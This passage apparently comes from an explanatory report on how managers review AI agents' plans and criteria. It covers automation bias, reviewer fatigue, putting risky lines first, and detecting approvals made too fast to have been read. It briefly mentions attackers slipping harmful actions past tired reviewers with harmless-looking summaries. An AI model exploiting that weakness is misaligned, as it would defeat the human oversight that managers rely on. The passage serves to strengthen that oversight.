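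None of these studies compared how many mistakes people caught with and without an agent's criteria. The closest evidence is Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which people accepted more faulty recommendations if they had answered questions first. A list of criteria could have the same effect. A manager who has approved five sensible criteria may assume that the page the agent writes meets them.

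The studies also didn't vary the length of a list or plan, so we don't know how many criteria are too many. Attention declines over a session, which is a reason to ask for one approval instead of 50 and to keep the list short. But a short list can leave out the line that matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates that attackers will exploit this with harmless-looking summaries for tired reviewers.

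The agent could put the lines most likely to be wrong or cause harm at the top. For the complaints summary, these would be its assumption about the board's vote and a statement that it won't email anyone without permission. The criteria about headings and layout can go underneath, where the manager can safely skip them.

The software could also check for signs that the manager has stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. A 200-word list takes most people around 50 seconds to read. If the manager approves it in four seconds, the agent could ask "What is the board voting on?", a question the manager can't answer by clicking "yes".
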